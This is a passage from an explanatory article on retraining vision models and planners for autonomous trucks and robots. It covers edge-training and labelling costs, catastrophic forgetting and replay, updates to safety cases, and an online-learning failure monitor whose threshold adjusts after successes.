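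Their own scheduler runs one task at a time and switches only between small batches of images. It met the deadlines in all ten set-ups, though it sometimes slowed training. However, the deadlines were between 0.6 and 1.2 seconds, and a truck moving at 10 metres a second travels 6 to 12 metres in that time. A detector that has to answer within a tenth of a second would leave much less time for training.

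Memory also limits training on the Jetson, whose main processor and graphics chip share 32 gigabytes. Training needs more memory than ordinary use because it has to keep each layer's results until the backward pass.

Training at full speed also takes a lot of power. One pass through the training data for ResNet, an image network, took 3.1 minutes at 51 watts, or 25.6 minutes in a mode that drew 15 watts. The slower mode used more than twice as much energy per pass because it ran much longer. A haul truck can easily supply 51 watts, but a drone's battery is small, and a computer sealed against dust and water can overheat. A truck could avoid most of these conflicts by training only while parked. If it parked for six hours a day, the 42 hours of training would take a week.

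### Labels and tests cost more than computation

Griffin and colleagues at the data-software company Voxel51 used standard rates to estimate the cost of labelling 70,000 driving images by hand. The images contain 1.29 million objects. At 7 seconds per object, drawing a box around each object would take about 2,500 hours, and a cheap labelling service would charge about $46,000. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports an actual purchase of 5,000 hours of work at €4.50 an hour, or €22,500, to relabel images from four existing datasets.

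A general-purpose model labelled the same 70,000 images in 19 minutes for $0.29. But its best F1 score against the human labels was 0.499. F1 combines the share of the model's boxes that were correct with the share of objects it found. If those two shares were equal, about half its boxes would be wrong and about half the objects would be missed. A truck's detector trained on such labels could learn to ignore people the labelling model had missed. Newer models may do better, but engineers would still need human labels to check them.

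Testing can cost far more still. By the rule of three, showing that a fleet has at most one dangerous failure per million hours takes 3 million hours without a failure. The table compares the three costs for an update with 10,000 new images. It assumes that these images have as many objects per image as the driving dataset and that testing costs only a dollar an hour.

| Part of the update | Amount of work | Cost |
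|---|---|---|
| Training in a data centre | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations | $2 |
| Labelling the new images | 184,000 objects, 357 hours | $6,600 |
| Repeating the whole failure-free test | 3 million hours | $3 million |

No company could repeat the whole test for every update, so engineers have to decide how much of the old evidence still applies. They can also test in simulation. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) calculated in *ContinualDrive* that detecting an improvement of 0.05 in a driving score that runs from 0 to 1 would take about 630 scenarios of 20 seconds each for one planner and 440 for another, or at most 3.5 hours of simulated driving. That is a short test, but an average score can improve while the car starts to fail in a scenario it used to handle.

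### How correcting false alarms can create misses

Suppose the truck's detector gives dust clouds a score of 0.6 for being a person, and people in dust a score of 0.7. The threshold is 0.5, so the truck stops for both. The engineers collect 10,000 pictures of dust, label them "nobody here" and train the detector on these pictures alone. Dust now scores 0.2. Because people in dust look partly like dust, their score also falls, to 0.4. The false alarms are gone, but the truck no longer stops for people in dust.

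A test on new pictures of empty dust would give a perfect result. The engineers would find the problem only if they also tested the detector on people in dust. They could then lower the threshold to 0.3 or, better, add pictures of people in dust to the training images.

*H2C* (2025) explains that this is a mild case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns from new data. Training changes the model's parameters to reduce errors on the examples it uses. Those parameters also determine what the model does in every other situation, but training doesn't count errors on examples it leaves out.

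*Latent Replay Detection* (2026), which tests object detectors for tiny computers, reports forgetting of 85.3% after training on new data alone. Methods that penalise departures from the old model reduced this to between 72% and 77%. Two replay methods, which mix stored old examples into the new training, reduced it to between 49% and 54%, but needed more memory than these computers have. Tests of this kind usually add new categories of object, which is a bigger change than adding pictures of dust.

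### What to change

Engineers have four main options, which they can also combine.

| Option | What it needs | What it can correct | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on all old and new data | All the old images, the most computation | Gaps in what the model has learned | Any ability may change |
| Train only part of the model | Less computation and memory | Errors that the fixed part gives enough information to correct | Old abilities can still suffer |
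| Replay a sample of old data | A store of old images | Forgetting | Losing abilities that the sample doesn't cover |
| Change only the threshold | Labelled examples with their scores | Too many alarms or too few | Fewer errors of one kind, more of the other |

In the example above, changing the threshold would have been the best option. With a threshold of 0.65, the original detector would ignore dust (0.6) and still stop for people (0.7). If dust had scored higher than people, no threshold could separate the two, and the engineers would have to change the model.

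How much time a partial update saves depends on which part of the network the engineers train. If they train only the last layer, they can run the rest of the network once on each image and reuse the stored results in all 50 passes. A million forward passes of 10 billion operations each take 17 minutes on the vehicle computer in the earlier example, and training a small last layer adds little, so the update takes well under an hour instead of 42 hours.

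*Learning on the Fly* (2026), which trains a drone's detector on one new kind of object at a time, compares several ways to choose which old images to replay. One takes up to 800 old images and replays the 200 on which the current model finds the smallest share of objects. Another prioritizes images on which the model now performs worse than when it first learned them. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) proves that a model can forget even when its training includes all the old data, and that the order in which it learns its tasks matters.

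Li and colleagues compared several of these options on PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, two planners that choose a car's path from the positions of the objects around it. They divided recorded traffic into seven groups of scenarios, trained each planner on one group after another, and then had the updated planners drive in simulation. The table shows the results of the main runs. Of the 56 scenarios, the original PlanTF passed 32 and the original Diffusion Planner passed 48. "Lost" counts scenarios that the original version passed and the updated one failed, and "gained" counts the reverse.

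| Version | PlanTF: score | Lost / gained | Diffusion Planner: score | Lost / gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.528 | – | 0.823 | – |
| All parameters trained | 0.258 | 19 / 4 | 0.538 | 14 / 3 |
| Only small added layers trained | 0.378 | 12 / 4 | 0.318 | 28 / 2 |
| Added layers, with replay | 0.454 | 9 / 5 | 0.828 | 1 / 2 |

No updated planner was measurably better than the original across 24 runs. These runs also varied the order of the groups and included a method that restricts how training can change the added layers. Replay protected Diffusion Planner well in the table, but in a larger test with 630 scenarios, the planner trained with replay scored 0.820 and the original scored 0.851. Training on all seven groups at once recovered much of the loss. PlanTF scored 0.480 this way when all its parameters were trained, which was still below the original, so forgetting wasn't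 the only problem.

Training on the group labelled "stationary" caused most of the damage to Diffusion Planner. When only the added layers were trained, it raised the average position error on the other groups by about 8 metres. Training on another group next largely reversed this increase, but the increase remained when "stationary" came last, as in the table. Replay prevented almost all of it, except when "stationary" came first and there were no earlier examples to replay.

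These results don't show that retraining always fails. A company would normally train on new data from a mix of scenarios instead of one kind at a time, and it could adjust the training method after a bad result. Reports of false braking fell sharply after Tesla updated its software, for example, though other causes may have contributed.

The tests also show that an updated planner can do better on a quick check and still drive worse. Li and colleagues compared each planned path with the path the human driver had taken. By that measure, 6 of the 12 updated versions of PlanTF were better than the original, but all 12 scored lower when they drove in the simulator. In total, the 12 versions failed 146 times on scenarios the original had passed, and passed 56 times on scenarios it had failed. Li and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each new version with the one in service and counting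 the scenarios that only the new version fails.

### Rebuilding the monitor and the safety case

Retraining a model can make its existing monitor inaccurate. The monitor that Vardal and colleagues built learned how much haze the old sign reader could tolerate. If the new sign reader tolerates more haze, the monitor will slow the car needlessly, and if the new reader tolerates less, the monitor will let the car drive too fast. A box monitor has a similar problem, because retraining changes the activations it checks.

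Rebuilding this kind of monitor takes little work if the conditions to imitate have not changed. The engineers run the new model on the degraded images, sort them again and train the monitor on the new groups. A model that needs 10 billion operations per image would process all 102,750 images in about five seconds in the data centre. Showing that the imitated haze still represents the conditions on the road takes more work.

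The safety case is harder to update. Picardi and colleagues explain that even a small change in the training data can have unpredictable effects on a model, so current practice is to repeat the whole assessment. They propose "transfer assurance", in which engineers keep the parts of the safety case that a change doesn't affect. For example, if a truck still does the same task on the same site, its safety requirements may stand, but engineers need to replace the test results and the evidence about the training data. In Vardal and colleagues' version, engineers also rebuild the monitors and justify again the choice of what to monitor.

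The idea comes from transfer learning, which keeps much of a network fixed and retrains the rest. But a small change to the parameters can still cause a large change in behaviour. The layers added to Diffusion Planner made up only 0.61% of its parameters, yet after only those layers were trained, it failed 28 of the 48 scenarios it had previously passed. Engineers therefore need to decide what to retest based on how the new model behaves rather than how much of it they changed.

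Software can help find which evidence an update affects. Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, attach tags to the parts of a safety case and turn each piece of evidence into a number or a logical formula that a computer can check. After a change, a search highlights the evidence that no longer holds, though it can find only the connections that somebody has recorded. Their example is the camera-based emergency brake of a driverless factory vehicle.

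The update process needs evidence too. A safety-case template by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) covers whether the agreed changes are adequate and whether engineers have implemented and installed them correctly, and lists "defeaters", or reasons to doubt these claims. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes safety cases that remain open after release, so that evidence from working machines can strengthen or overturn a claim. Waymo's school-bus fault shows why this matters, because an update to one part of the software made a previously acceptable feature dangerous.

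### A monitor that keeps learning

Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, avoid rebuilding the monitor by letting it learn while the robot works. Their monitor reads the activations of a VLA model and predicts whether the current episode, meaning one attempt at a task, will fail. They train a small network in advance and then fix everything except its last layer, which has 130 weights. After each episode, the software learns whether the robot succeeded and calculates these weights again. Leaving out a small stabilising term, it chooses the weights *θ* that minimise:

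(squared errors in predicting past outcomes) + *a*‖*θ* − *θ*₀‖²

Here *θ*₀ stands for the original weights, and *a* sets how strongly the calculation pulls the new weights towards them. The new weights stay close to the originals when there are few outcomes and can move further as outcomes accumulate. The software stores running totals instead of old episodes, so its memory use doesn't grow.

The monitor took about 2.2 milliseconds per call to the robot's model on one processor core of a small Jetson computer, or 0.44% of the time between calls. Retraining a monitor on all past outcomes took up to 13.8 seconds on the same core.

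In simulation, the researchers changed conditions such as the lighting, the camera position and the colour of objects without giving the monitor any signal that they had changed. They measured how often the monitor scored a failed episode above a successful one of the same task; random guessing would do so 50% of the time. The monitor beat an otherwise identical one with fixed weights by 2 to 5 percentage points on four of five test suites, and there was no clear difference on the fifth.

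Another test replayed 434 recorded runs of real robot arms. After a switch to a different task or version of the robot's model, the fixed monitor scored 53.6% and the learning one 65.6%. Retraining every 20 runs on all past runs gave 62.5%. Learning brought no gain in the first ten runs after a switch. Before any switch, the learning monitor did worse than the fixed one (56% compared with 62%), because a few new outcomes added more noise than information.

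### Why the threshold should move only after successes

Updating the weights changes the scores, so the threshold has to change too. Jadhav and colleagues aim for false alarms in 10% of successful episodes. After a success with an alarm, the software raises the threshold by 0.045, and after a success without one, it lowers the threshold by 0.005. These changes balance when one success in ten has an alarm. After a failure, the threshold stays the same, because an alarm in a failed episode isn't false.

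This kept false alarms between 8.2% and 8.9% of successful episodes across the simulated suites, except under compound drift, when lighting and objects changed together and false alarms rose to between 19% and 37%. Failures were then so common that the software had few successes to use in correcting the threshold. On one suite, 78% of these episodes failed, which leaves about 13 successes in a block of 60. The method guarantees a false-alarm rate close to the target over a long period, but not in each new condition, and it doesn't guarantee how many failures the monitor will catch.

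On one suite, the researchers also tried updating the threshold after every episode. With this change, the monitor flagged 29% of failures by the end of the episode, down from 94%, and its false alarm rate fell from 8.2% to 0.5%.

The reason is that this rule aims for alarms in 10% of all episodes, whether or not they fail. Suppose 33 of every 100 episodes fail and the monitor correctly flags 31 of them. Because 31 alarms is far above the target of ten, the rule keeps raising the threshold until only about ten remain. Even if all ten are correct, the monitor now flags only 30% of failures. A truck fleet operator would make the same mistake by adjusting a monitor to produce a fixed number of stops a day, because the monitor would become less sensitive on a day with many real hazards.

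The method depends on accurate records of how each episode ended. When the researchers reversed a fifth of the outcomes given to the last layer, the monitor did worse on every test suite. A robot arm's failures are frequent and usually easy to see, but a truck's near miss may go unrecorded, and the trip then counts as a success. If the truck's monitor had sounded an alarm, the software would count that alarm as false and raise the threshold. In the EU, a safety component that keeps learning in use also needs an independent assessment under the new machinery rules.

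Stopping the machine after an alarm also makes it harder to learn whether the alarm was right. Jadhav and colleagues tested the effect of this by stopping the simulated robot at about half of its alarms and letting it continue after the rest. The monitor's scores changed little. A robot arm can continue after an alarm to check it, but a truck can't safely do that when the alarm may be for a person.
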